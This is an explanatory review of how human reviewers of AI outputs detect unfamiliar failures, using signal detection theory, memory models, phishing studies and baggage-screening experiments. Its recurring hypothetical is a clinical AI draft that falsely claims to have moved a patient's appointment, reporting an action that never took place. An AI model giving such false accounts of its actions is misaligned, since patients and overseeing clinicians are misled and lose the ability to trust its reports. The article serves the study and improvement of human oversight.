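# How human reviewers of AI outputs detect novel failures, and what affects their detection rate

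## What counts as a novel failure, and how detection is scored

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. The reviewer reads a drafted letter, a scan report, a piece of code or a log of actions, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many organisations use reviewers even where no law requires it. Review protects people only to the extent that reviewers notice failures, meaning outputs or actions that are wrong or harmful by the standard the reviewer has to apply. Reviewers miss some failures, and there is reason to suspect that they miss more of those unlike any they have seen before. Much of the best evidence comes from other inspection work, such as baggage screening, and only some from people checking AI.

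### The reviewer's task

In some clinics, doctors review AI output when they answer patients' messages from online portals. A large language model drafts the reply, and the doctor reads, edits and sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots among them, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock describes a later Dartmouth analysis of about 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. Many of the drafts were too long or asked the patient no follow-up questions, and some contained wrong or irrelevant medical details that the physician had to find and remove.

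Suppose a patient writes that her new blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy, and the model's draft reply tells her to drink more water. This failure is familiar to a doctor who knows that these drafts tend to skip follow-up questions, and she will look for the missing one (has the patient fainted?). Now suppose the draft ends with "I have moved your appointment to Thursday", which looks just like a sentence that clinics send every day, but the model has no access to the appointment book and nobody has moved the appointment. If the doctor has never seen or been warned about drafts that report actions that did not happen, the failure is novel to her.

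Whether an output is a failure depends on the standard, which is easier to state for a drug dose than for fairness in hiring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and leaves open whether the overseer at the firm using a hiring system must follow the provider's interpretation of fairness. The accepted answer may also change over time, so an output that a reviewer rightly passed last year could be a failure this year. She could then face a new type of failure even though the AI system has not changed.

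### New to whom?

"Novel" can mean that a failure is new to the reviewer, missing from the written guidance, or new to everyone. A failure can easily be novel in one sense but not another. The vendor's engineers may have known about invented appointments for months while the clinic's checklist omits them. Or the checklist may cover them on page 14, but the doctor hasn't read that far. A failure that is new to everyone must also be missing from the guidance and new to the reviewer, but neither of those makes it new to everyone.

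In measuring what reviewers detect, a failure counts as novel if the reviewer has never recognized one of its type, or read or heard about one. The same draft can therefore contain a novel failure for one reviewer and a familiar one for another. For example, an AI might draft a message for a doctor that mentions an invented appointment. This type of failure stops being novel to her once she catches it or hears of it. If she sends the message without noticing, and no complaint comes back, it stays novel because she never learned that the sentence was false.

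Nobody can write guidance about failures that are new to everyone, or plant copies of them among the outputs to test whether reviewers catch them. Such failures will probably keep appearing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the growing agency of AI systems among the main challenges for oversight, since it can lead to new anomalies and so to new risks.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between novelty and surprise. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) describe a thing as novel if the observer finds no match for it in memory, and as surprising if it differs from what the observer expected. Even a thoroughly familiar event can therefore be surprising. A doctor who has seen wrong doses all her working life may well be surprised to find one in a draft from a system that has been reliable for a year.

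Barto and colleagues also take up two distinctions from the psychologist D. E. Berlyne that complicate any simple definition of novelty. The first is between something the observer has never encountered and something she has merely not encountered for the last few days or minutes. By the definition above, a type of failure that the doctor met once, four years ago, counts as familiar, even if she has forgotten it. The second is between absolute novelty, where some features of a stimulus are new to the observer, and relative novelty, where familiar features occur in a new combination. The invented appointment is only relatively novel, because every word of it is ordinary. Berlyne thought that for an adult any new experience must resemble many earlier ones.

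If he was right, then a "type" of failure is partly a choice made by whoever sorts the failures. One analyst will file the invented appointment as a new type, and another as one more inaccurate detail. The more narrowly an analyst defines the types, the more novel failures they will find. No level of detail is obviously correct, so figures for novel failures from two sources may not be comparable until we know how each source defined its types.

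### Rare failures and subtle failures

A novel failure can be common. If a software update causes the model to invent an appointment in one draft out of ten, that failure is novel to the doctor on the first morning after the update, even though it is very common. A failure can also be rare but familiar, such as a draft that answers the wrong patient's question. This may happen only once in several years, but the doctor has heard about it in training and checks the name each time.

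Some researchers define novelty by frequency. In the learning model behind *Novelty is not surprise*, a state is more novel the less often it has occurred, regardless of what the observer expected. In machine learning, a common method labels an input novel if its estimated probability is low. Barto and colleagues object that this method presupposes a system able to represent every possible observation in advance, which leaves out observations that fit no existing category. Studies of reviewers also need to distinguish novelty from rarity because rarity alone can lower detection, even when people know exactly what they are looking for. A study that compares rare novel failures with common familiar ones cannot separate the effects of novelty and rarity.

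Subtlety is separate from novelty. A failure is subtle if even a person who knows the type finds it hard to see. A dose of 5 mg where the record has 2.5 mg is familiar but subtle, while a reply written in the wrong language could be novel and obvious. Omissions are often subtle. *For the record*, a review of voice technology that drafts clinical notes, reports that they may be particularly hard to identify because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. Knowing that drafts leave things out helps, but the clinician still has to notice each omission without any text to point to it.

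### From oversight to signal detection

Catching failures is only one part of overseeing an AI system. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to mitigate its risks sufficiently, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

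Reviewers can have a high detection rate without providing effective oversight. A doctor reviewing AI-drafted messages might catch forty typing errors but miss one lethal dose, or catch the dose but have no way to stop the message. Still, in most review work, people correct only the failures that someone notices, so detection limits what review can achieve.

Gaube and colleagues split monitoring into three preconditions. The relevant cues must be available to the reviewer, she must detect them, and she must interpret them correctly. These preconditions help to identify the step at which a reviewer misses a novel failure. With the invented appointment, the cue may be on the screen and the doctor may well read it, but she has no reason to take an ordinary sentence as a sign of trouble.

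In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight of high-risk systems depends on reliably detecting errors (both inaccurate and unfair outputs), and that researchers should study this with signal detection theory. Psychologists first used the theory to study how people tell a faint tone from silence, and later applied it to medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection. It is straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs. For unfair ones, Langer and colleagues say, somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no way to determine which outputs the reviewer should have flagged. Some unfairness also shows up only across many decisions, so scoring single outputs will miss it. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment on reviewers, but the method has since been used, for instance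 in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, which reports two online experiments that scored people this way as they validated information extracted with the help of AI.

### Hits, false alarms and the two things behind them

A reviewer's verdict on an output has one of four results. If the output is a failure, she either flags it (a hit) or passes it (a miss). If the output is sound, she either flags it (a false alarm) or passes it (a correct acceptance, which psychologists call a "correct rejection" even though the reviewer accepts the output). The detection rate is the number of hits divided by the number of failures, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound outputs.

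A detection rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of sound drafts wrongly flagged, because a reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Signal detection theory therefore measures how well a reviewer tells failures from sound drafts separately from how readily she flags. It represents her impression of how wrong a draft seems as a number. These numbers are higher on average for failures than for sound drafts, but the two distributions overlap. She flags a draft when its number passes a cut-off, called the criterion. Her sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two distributions.

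Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width whose peaks lie two standard deviations apart. With the cut-off half a standard deviation above the lower peak, the observer catches 93% of signals and raises a false alarm on 31% of the rest. If the same observer moves the cut-off up by one standard deviation, the figures become 69% and 7%. She has become no worse at telling the two apart and merely demands more evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the same in both cases:

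d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell signals from noise. In the illustration, d′ is 2. The formula gives a measure that doesn't depend on the criterion only if both spreads are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal-width assumption is particularly doubtful and that yes-or-no verdicts cannot test it. Testing it requires graded ratings from the observer, for example of how suspicious each draft seems on a scale from one to six.

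Distinguishing a change in sensitivity from a change in the criterion matters because they need different remedies. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this usually happens because the criterion changes, and that remedies designed for that problem would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had dropped instead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compares two designs of AI decision support, found that the design can change how much evidence people require even when their performance stays the same, and that domain experts were also affected. The best criterion depends on how common signals are and on the costs and benefits of each kind of verdict, according to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018).

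### A worked example

In a hypothetical clinic, one doctor reviews 1,000 drafts. Twenty are failures, 15 of familiar types and 5 of novel ones.

| Drafts | Number | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 15 | 12 | 3 | 80% | 2.5 |
| Novel failures | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| All failures | 20 | 13 | 7 | 65% | 2.0 |
| Sound drafts | 980 | 49 | 931 | 5% | – |

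Her verdict is correct on 944 drafts, or 94.4%, which is lower than the 98% a doctor would score by passing every draft unread. Her overall detection rate of 65% is more informative, but it combines a rate of 80% for familiar failures with 20% for novel ones. For familiar failures, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. For novel ones, it is z(0.20) − z(0.05) = −0.84 + 1.64, or about 0.8.

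Both calculations use the same false-alarm rate, because sound drafts contain neither familiar nor novel failures. That rate alone determines where the cut-off lies relative to the sound drafts, as a worked example from McMaster University shows. Here the cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations above their average, and the doctor applies it to every draft. On this reading, the gap between 80% and 20% reflects a difference in sensitivity rather than criterion, because novel failures look less wrong to her.

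The common measure of the criterion, c, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is the cut-off's distance from the point where the two curves cross, not from the average of the sound drafts. The doctor's cut-off is the same for both kinds of failure, but c is 0.40 for familiar failures and 1.24 for novel ones. The curve for novel failures lies closer to the curve for sound drafts, so the crossing point is further below her cut-off. The higher c therefore doesn't mean that she required stronger evidence for novel failures.

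The conclusion assumes that the doctor has a single scale of suspicion and a single cut-off, which may not be true. She may have found the line about Thursday odd but let it go because she was unsure whether an odd promise counts as an error. She would then be applying a stricter criterion to oddities she cannot name, and an analyst could not see this from the pooled total of 49 false alarms. If she had to give a reason for each flag, the analyst could begin to sort the false alarms by kind.

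The figure for novel failures is also fragile because it is based on five drafts. If she had caught two of them, d′ would be about 1.4. If she had caught none, the formula would give no finite value, and a standard correction (adding 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of failures and sound drafts) would put d′ near 0.3.

If the gap is in sensitivity, telling the doctor to be more suspicious would produce many false alarms. With a d′ of 0.8, she could detect 80% of novel failures only by lowering her cut-off until she also flagged about 505 of the 980 sound drafts.

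## Models of how memory, similarity and recency decide what a reviewer notices

In the worked example, novel failures looked less wrong to the doctor than familiar ones did. Two well-developed psychological models explain that impression through memory. In both, a reviewer judges a new output by comparing it with stored cases, which are past outputs she remembers along with their verdicts. Researchers have tested the models on tasks such as sorting dot patterns and spotting fraudulent emails, so applying them to reviewers of AI outputs is mostly inference.

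### Similarity to stored cases

Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets out the generalized context model, which extends earlier work by Medin and Schaffer. The model treats each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are the item's features. For a drafted reply, these might be its length, its topic and the doses it mentions. The more two items differ on these features, the greater the distance between them, and similarity falls steeply with distance:

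similarity = exp(−c × distance)

Identical items have a similarity of 1. The constant c sets how finely the person distinguishes items, and has nothing to do with the criterion measure c from signal detection theory. The chance that she calls a new item a failure is

P(failure) = summed similarity to stored failures ÷ summed similarity to all stored cases

A case that has come up often counts more heavily in both sums.

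Suppose c is 1 and the reviewer remembers one failure and three sound outputs. A new failure is at distance 0.5 from the remembered failure and distance 1 from each sound output. Its similarity to the remembered failure is exp(−0.5), or 0.607, and its summed similarity to the sound outputs is 3 × exp(−1), or 1.104. She flags it with probability 0.607 ÷ (0.607 + 1.104), or about 0.35. If the new failure is instead at distance 3 from the remembered one, its similarity to that failure drops to 0.050 and the probability to about 0.04. The table adds a third output, which is far from everything she remembers.

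| New failure | Distance to stored failure | Distance to each sound output | Chance of a flag | Summed similarity to all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the stored failure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.71 |
| Resembles sound outputs | 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| Resembles nothing stored | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

By this formula, reviewers are most likely to miss novel failures that look like sound work, such as the invented appointment. They would catch a failure that resembles no stored case more often, but only because the formula then sets the chance of flagging it to the share of failures among the stored cases, which is one in four here. A doctor who remembers 20 failures among 1,000 drafts would flag such an output only 2% of the time.

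Detection also depends on whether earlier misses are corrected. If the reviewer passes the second failure in the table and nobody corrects her, she stores it as a fourth sound output, and her chance of flagging an exact copy falls by half, to about 0.02. If somebody tells her that the output she passed was a failure, her chance of flagging the copy is about 0.49. On this model, the lack of correction is one reason a reviewer can keep missing a novel failure that she has already read several times.

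A reviewer who becomes better at telling outputs apart can become worse at catching some failures. In this example, when c is raised to 2, her chance of flagging the failure that resembles the stored one rises from 0.35 to 0.48, but her chance of flagging the failure that resembles sound outputs falls from 0.04 to 0.006.

### Evidence for stored cases

Nosofsky tested the model on data that other psychologists had collected. In one experiment, people learned to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs by age, education and marital status. They were most confident about the typical member of each club, although they had never seen that description during training. The descriptions they had seen most often felt the most familiar. Earlier researchers took these patterns as evidence that people store an abstract summary of each club as well as the individual cases. Nosofsky's model reproduced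 both patterns using only stored cases and one fitted parameter. The rank correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings was 0.95 for club membership and 0.94 for familiarity.

The familiarity predictions used the sum in the last column of the table. Nosofsky proposes that people recognise an item as old when its summed similarity to everything they remember is high enough. A new item can therefore feel old, as happened in another experiment he reanalysed. Eighteen people learned to sort dot patterns into categories of 4, 8 or 12 members. A week later, they had to pick the pattern they had seen before from a set of three. The two new patterns were equally far from the old one, but one was nearer the centre of the category.

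| Pattern chosen as old | Category of 4 | Category of 8 | Category of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old pattern | 58% | 46% | 43% |
| New, nearer the centre | 28% | 36% | 39% |
| New, further out | 14% | 18% | 18% |

In the largest category, people picked the central new pattern almost as often as the real one. For a reviewer who has read thousands of sound drafts, those drafts form a very large category, and a novel failure worded like an ordinary draft would fall near its centre. If the result carries over, long experience of a reliable system could make such a failure feel more familiar. However, the people in these experiments were not looking for errors, and dot patterns have no meaning to check.

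### Adding time

The generalized context model takes account of how often a case has occurred but not of when. Instance-based learning theory, which Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere proposed in 2003, adds recency. It borrows its account of memory from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. Cranford, Singh and colleagues, in *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, use it to predict how people judge emails. Each stored case consists of an email's content and a classification. When a new email arrives, every stored case *i* receives an activation:

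Aᵢ = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d)) + MP × Σₖ Simₖ + εᵢ

The first term covers frequency and recency. Each encounter with the case adds to the sum, and tⱼ is the time since the *j*th encounter. The decay rate d (unrelated to d′) sets how fast old encounters lose their influence. The second term, partial match, adds up the similarity between the case and the new email on each element, such as the sender, subject line and body, and multiplies the total by a weight, MP. The last term is random noise, which lets the same person judge the same email differently at different times.

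Activation then determines the probability of retrieving each case:

Pᵢ = exp(Aᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ ÷ τ)

A low value of the temperature τ concentrates retrieval on the most active cases. The final step, called blending, produces one answer from all the cases together. The answer is the value V that minimises

Σᵢ Pᵢ × (1 − Sim(V, Vᵢ))²

where Vᵢ is the verdict stored with case *i*. If the only verdicts are "failure" and "sound", and they have no similarity to each other, V is simply the verdict whose cases have the larger total probability of retrieval. On a numerical scale, such as a suspicion rating, blending gives something close to a weighted average.

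The usual decay rate is 0.5. If time is counted in items reviewed, a case seen one item ago has a weight of 1^(−0.5), or 1, and a case seen 16 items ago has a weight of 16^(−0.5), or 0.25. The reviewer would need to have seen the older case four times at about that distance for it to have the same weight as the recent one. The effect on retrieval can be much larger than four to one, because the formula divides activation by the temperature. At Cranford and colleagues' temperature of about 0.35, the recent case is about 50 times as likely to come to mind as an equally similar one from 16 items ago.

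Similarity can make up for age. With MP at 2, as in their model, the older case is as easy to recall as the newer one if its total similarity to the new email is higher by about 0.7, where a perfect match on one element counts as 1. A reviewer could therefore still recall an old failure when she sees a close copy of it, but a loosely related failure would be less likely to remind her of it, especially after a long run of sound outputs.

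### What phishing experiments found

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to trick the reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful link. Spotting one is like reviewing AI outputs, because bad items are rare and look much like good ones. But a criminal designs the email to deceive, whereas most AI failures don't come from someone trying to fool the reviewer.

Cranford and colleagues compared their model with 298 people who judged 60 emails each. Two of the first ten emails and two of the last ten were phishing. The 40 emails in between were training with feedback, and 25%, 50% or 75% of them were phishing, depending on the group. People who saw more phishing in training caught more of it afterwards, but also raised more false alarms. The model reproduced this pattern, though the frequency of phishing in training affected it slightly more than it affected people.

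A lower criterion produces both more hits and more false alarms. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, also report that frequent phishing in training affected people's response bias. People were better at telling phishing from legitimate email when they received detailed feedback than when they were told only the outcome. Showing reviewers many failures may therefore make them readier to flag outputs in general, without helping them tell novel failures from acceptable outputs.

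The agreement between the model and the 298 people is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cranford and colleagues adjusted the model after an earlier version had performed worse. They set the decay rate to 0, which removes the effect of recency, because at the usual 0.5 the model classified too many emails as legitimate. They also started it with five phishing and five legitimate emails in memory. Real inboxes contain far more legitimate mail, but starting with a more realistic mix led to the same error. They suggest that phishing emails may be more memorable, or that people in an experiment expect to find some. Either would matter for review. For example, a doctor working through her messages on a normal day has much less reason to expect a failure than a volunteer in a phishing study.

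Evidence for a recency effect is mixed. In an experiment by Hakim and colleagues, people rated emails for suspiciousness, and each rating tended to resemble the one before. That similarity could come from a habit of repeating similar answers as easily as from memory of the last email. In contrast, Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* describes a large field study in which employees who had completed their annual training within the past 30 days did no better against simulated phishing than those more than a year overdue. However, this study concerned the recency of training rather than of individual cases.

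The support for similarity is stronger. Singh and colleagues found in 2020 that people detected phishing less accurately the more its features resembled those of legitimate emails. Harmless emails can also seem more suspicious when they resemble phishing. In Hakim's experiment, 97 participants rated harmless emails made by toning down simulated phishing emails at nearly 2.5 on a four-point scale of suspicion, compared with about 2 for real harmless emails and almost 3 for phishing. Cranford and colleagues' model reproduced these averages on the same task, but only after they added two extra simulated phishing emails to its starting memory.

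The email's content also made a large difference in the field study, where 1.8% of employees fell for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Similarity could explain the gap, since a vacation memo looks like normal office mail and a password request looks like a typical scam, but employees may also have fallen for the vacation email because they care about their vacations.

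How similar an email seems to past ones depends on how the person interprets it. Xu (2023), in *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning*, found that models that coded emails by the meaning people gave them predicted people's decisions more accurately than models that used only the text's semantic properties. *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions* reports a substantial improvement from inferring how recipients interpret an email's content and intent. The wording of the invented appointment resembles that of thousands of sound sentences. But a doctor who reads it as a statement that the model has done something might connect it with a draft that falsely said a prescription had been sent, and become suspicious.

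Of the phishing experiments, the one with 60 emails comes closest to testing novelty. Its last ten emails deliberately came from a different distribution from the rest, according to Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024), who reused data from 297 of its participants in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*. But each person saw only two phishing emails among those ten, and a different distribution need not mean a new type of phishing. Experiments in which people search for unfamiliar knives test the effect of novelty more directly.

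Chen and colleagues also built neural networks that predict a person's next verdict from her earlier ones. The networks predicted people's decisions significantly better than instance-based learning did, and the most accurate was a fine-tuned language model. This supports the general idea that a person's own history shapes her judgments, but it suggests that the fixed formulas of instance-based learning don't fully describe how.

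### A simulated defender against cyber attacks

Security analysts also look for rare threats among many harmless events. *Cyber Situation Awareness* (Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez, 2013) presents an instance-based learning model of an analyst watching a computer network. The model shows what instance-based learning theory implies when a reviewer remembers many threats or few. The study had no human participants, and Dutt and colleagues say the predictions still need checking against human data.

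The simulated analyst watched sequences of 25 network events, eight of which were threats. For each event, it retrieved the most active stored case and adopted that case's verdict. In one version, 90% of the stored cases were threats, and in the other, 10% were. The analyst declared an attack and stopped after perceiving one threat in some runs and seven in others. The attacker placed all eight threats either at the start of the sequence or at the end.

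| Stored cases | Threats needed to stop | d′, threats first | d′, threats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% threats | 1 | 2.71 | −2.63 |
| 90% threats | 7 | 2.26 | −2.63 |
| 10% threats | 1 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 10% threats | 7 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

With few threats in memory, the analyst could barely tell threats from harmless events in any condition. Most reviewers of a reasonably reliable AI system are in a similar position. Filling the memory with threats improved detection when the attack came early but made it much worse when the attack came late. In the late condition, the analyst mistook harmless events for threats, raised the alarm and stopped, often before the real threats arrived. Dutt and colleagues scored only the events that the analyst saw before stopping, so the large negative values partly reflect this rule. A reviewer who judges every output separately would not have this problem.

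The result gives little support to the idea that remembering many failures is enough, because the simulated analyst with many threats in memory was quick to see threats even when there were none. The study varied only how many threats the analyst remembered and when threats arrived, so it doesn't show how the analyst would handle a threat unlike any in memory.

### Rules and departures from the normal

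Besides relying on memory of past cases, a reviewer can also catch failures by applying a rule, such as "every dose in the reply must match the record". This lets her reject an output that resembles nothing she has seen. Whether that counts as catching a *novel* failure depends on how general the rule is. "Watch for invented appointments" covers only a known type of failure, but "check every claim about what has been done" also covers prescriptions falsely reported as sent and failures that the rule's author never imagined.

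In one formal version of this account, people divide the space of items with a boundary and respond according to which side an item falls on. This model often makes much the same predictions as an exemplar model, which is based on stored cases. *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization* (Maddox and Ashby, 1993) found that the two kinds of model gave roughly equivalent accounts when the items in each category were normally distributed and the best boundary was a straight line.

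It is hard to tell whether a reviewer is comparing outputs with remembered cases or applying a rule, as a small calculation shows. Suppose she judges doses on a single scale of error and remembers three sound drafts at 0 and one failure at 2. With its sensitivity parameter c set to 1, the generalized context model gives a new dose at 2 a 71% chance of being flagged. A dose at 10 has the same chance, because moving further out reduces its similarity to all four cases in the same proportion. A reviewer who flags anything above a boundary at 1 would flag both doses too. Under both accounts, then, she will often catch more extreme versions of a failure she knows. The accounts differ more when a failure is wrong in some new respect. A reviewer with a suitably general rule could catch it, but one relying on her memory of wrong doses probably could not.

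Nosofsky and Johansen defend models based on stored cases. They argue that similarity changes with context, as people shift attention between features and become more or less sensitive to differences. A person who attends to only one feature will therefore judge from stored cases much as if she were applying a rule about that feature. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since an analyst can choose the attention weights after seeing the answers. The generalized context model also doesn't explain by itself what makes a reviewer attend to a feature that has never mattered before.

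Some features may get more attention than others. In Nosofsky's club experiment, a value of 4 on any feature meant that the person described belonged to neither club. Participants found the description made up entirely of 4s much more familiar than the model predicted. Nosofsky suggests that they had attended selectively to the 4s and stored only part of the descriptions that contained them.

A reviewer might also catch a failure by noticing that an output is unusual, without knowing what is wrong with it, but this does little for novel failures that look ordinary. In the first table, a reviewer who flagged every output with a summed similarity below 0.5 would catch the failure that resembles nothing, whose sum of 0.20 is far below the others. She would still pass the failure that resembles sound outputs, whose sum is 1.15. She would also raise false alarms on sound but unusual drafts, such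 as a reply to a patient with a very rare disease.

Some phishing trials compared rule-based training with mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about a message before acting. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports that in a field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students, faculty and staff, mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than rule-based training did. *Learning Not to Take the Bait* found that mindfulness training also made people better at telling phishing from legitimate email, though this skill faded about as fast as it did after rule-based training. If rules cover only known tricks, a habit of stopping to think should work better on unknown ones. The two studies support this idea only indirectly, because neither shows that mindfulness training had a greater advantage on unfamiliar kinds of phishing.

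Reviewers may well use both memory and rules. Xu found that instance-based learning predicted people's responses better when they decided quickly and intuitively. A doctor reviewing forty drafts in a morning may rely mostly on their resemblance to past drafts, but may check every claim when given ten minutes for a single draft. If so, the memory models would describe hurried review better than careful review.

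### Models fitted to reviewers of AI outputs

None of the studies above fitted either model to people checking an AI system's work for failures, though others may have. The nearest cases are in security. *Modeling the Training of Human and GPT-4 Social Engineering Attack Recognition* (Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) had people judge phishing emails written by humans, by the language model GPT-4 or by both. The emails written by both were harder to judge than the others. Some of the text was therefore AI-generated, but participants were looking for fraud rather than for the model's mistakes. *Understanding Cyber Situational Awareness in a Cyber Security Game involving Recommendations* (Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues, 2018) studied defenders who receive recommendations from an intrusion detection system. Their task is closer to review in one respect, because they have to decide whether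 to trust an automated system's output.

A researcher fitting such a model to the doctor would need to know which drafts she had read, in what order, what she decided about each and whether anyone corrected her. Clinic software could record most of that, but measuring how similar the drafts seem to her would be harder. For a novel failure, the model's prediction depends on whether she sees "I have moved your appointment to Thursday" as one more polite sentence or as a claim that somebody ought to check.

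## Visual-search experiments with unfamiliar and rare targets

In visual-search experiments, people look at pictures, some of which contain a target, such as a knife in a packed suitcase, and say whether the target is there. Researchers can control what participants have seen before, so they can make the target unfamiliar or rare and measure how much more often participants miss it. The participants in the experiments below weren't reviewing AI outputs, so any conclusions about reviewers are inferences.

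### New knives after practice

In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) had 16 young adults look for knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags. Each person completed five sessions of 300 bags, 60 of which contained a knife. The researchers divided eight knives into two sets of four, so that knives in the same set looked more alike than knives from different sets. Each person saw only knives from one set in the first four sessions and only knives from the other set in the fifth. People learned after every bag whether they had been right, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

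| Measure | First practice session | Last practice session | New knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives detected | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Knives the person looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Detected, when looked at | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Time to a correct "knife" | 1.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Time to a correct "no knife" | 3.9 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |

Practice raised the detection rate by nine percentage points, and switching to new knives lowered it by four. d′, computed from these averages, rose from about 2.2 to 2.6 and then fell to about 2.5. Eye-tracking data show that after practice people were no more likely to look at the knife, but they recognised it more often when they did. About two-thirds of this improvement (8 of 12 points) carried over to the new knives. People also needed fewer eye movements to reach the knife, which McCarley and colleagues attribute to less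 redundant scanning in general rather than to any skill in finding knives.

The journal article describes the recognition skills as largely general, and its figures support that reading, since people did reliably better with the new knives than they had in their first session. Kramer sounded more discouraging in a University of Illinois News Bureau account, where he said that training was for the most part relatively specific to the items people had trained on.

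Still, the four-point loss probably understates how much novelty lowers detection. McCarley and colleagues point out that all the targets were knives and that they had warned people the knives would change. Each new knife also appeared about 15 times in the last session, with feedback every time, so most of the encounters behind the 76% were repeats. And the new knives were only new examples of a type people were already looking for. A doctor who has never heard that AI drafts can report actions that did not happen is in a worse position.

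The University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes experiments in which J. David Smith and colleagues had people search complex displays where the same target images recurred from time to time. Detection improved while the images repeated and dropped sharply when unfamiliar members of the same category replaced them. This happened with abstract shapes and with pictures of knives, guns and scissors. British aviation security had already seen a similar pattern among working screeners, whose detection of test images rose steadily until the images changed. The university's announcement gives no detection rates, so the drop can't be compared with the four-point drop that McCarley and colleagues found. But the similar results from the laboratory and the airport make it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to student volunteers.

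Smith attributes this to people relying on familiarity with particular images instead of knowledge of the category. In companion experiments, his group found that people had surprising difficulty picking out members of a category from a complex display, even when they had trained intensively and nothing covered the target.

In an experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, 12 observers searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain categories. When category targets made up a fifth of all targets, observers missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. When the two kinds were equally common, the error rates were 23% for category targets and 9% for specific ones. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. The experiment was meant to model incidental findings in radiology, which are abnormalities the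 radiologist was not asked to look for. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* also reports that people are more likely to miss a target when they know only its category.

Reviewers search for both specific and broadly defined targets. A doctor checking doses against the record has a specific target. If she is also supposed to notice "anything else that is wrong", she is searching for a very broad category of errors that seldom appear. Observers in the experiments missed the most targets under these conditions.

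### Learning what is safe

Practice with known threats may do little to help people detect a threat that nobody has thought of. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) instead trained people to recognise safe items, so that they could rule these out and focus on whatever was left.

Their first experiment split 60 participants without screening experience into three equal groups. On each training trial, participants saw one X-rayed object, chose its category from a list of 14 and learned whether they were right. One group sorted 196 threats, such as explosives and firearms, another sorted 196 safe items, and the third sorted 98 of each. The researchers told the group trained on threats to treat anything they did not recognise as safe, and the group trained on safe items to treat anything they did not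 recognise as dangerous. Everyone then judged 168 bags of six items, with five seconds to view each bag. Half of the bags contained a threat, and none of these individual threats had appeared in training.

| Training | Threats detected | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Safe items only ("targetless") | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 0.19 |

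Targetless training made people better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, but they caught fewer threats than the threat-trained group. Their sensitivity improved because false alarms fell by more than half. The value of this gain depends on how an employer uses it. If the targetless group had flagged bags as readily as the threat-trained group, with a false-alarm rate of 38%, a d′ of 1.46 implies that they would have caught about 88% of threats. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues did not test whether people can be made to flag bags that readily without losing sensitivity.

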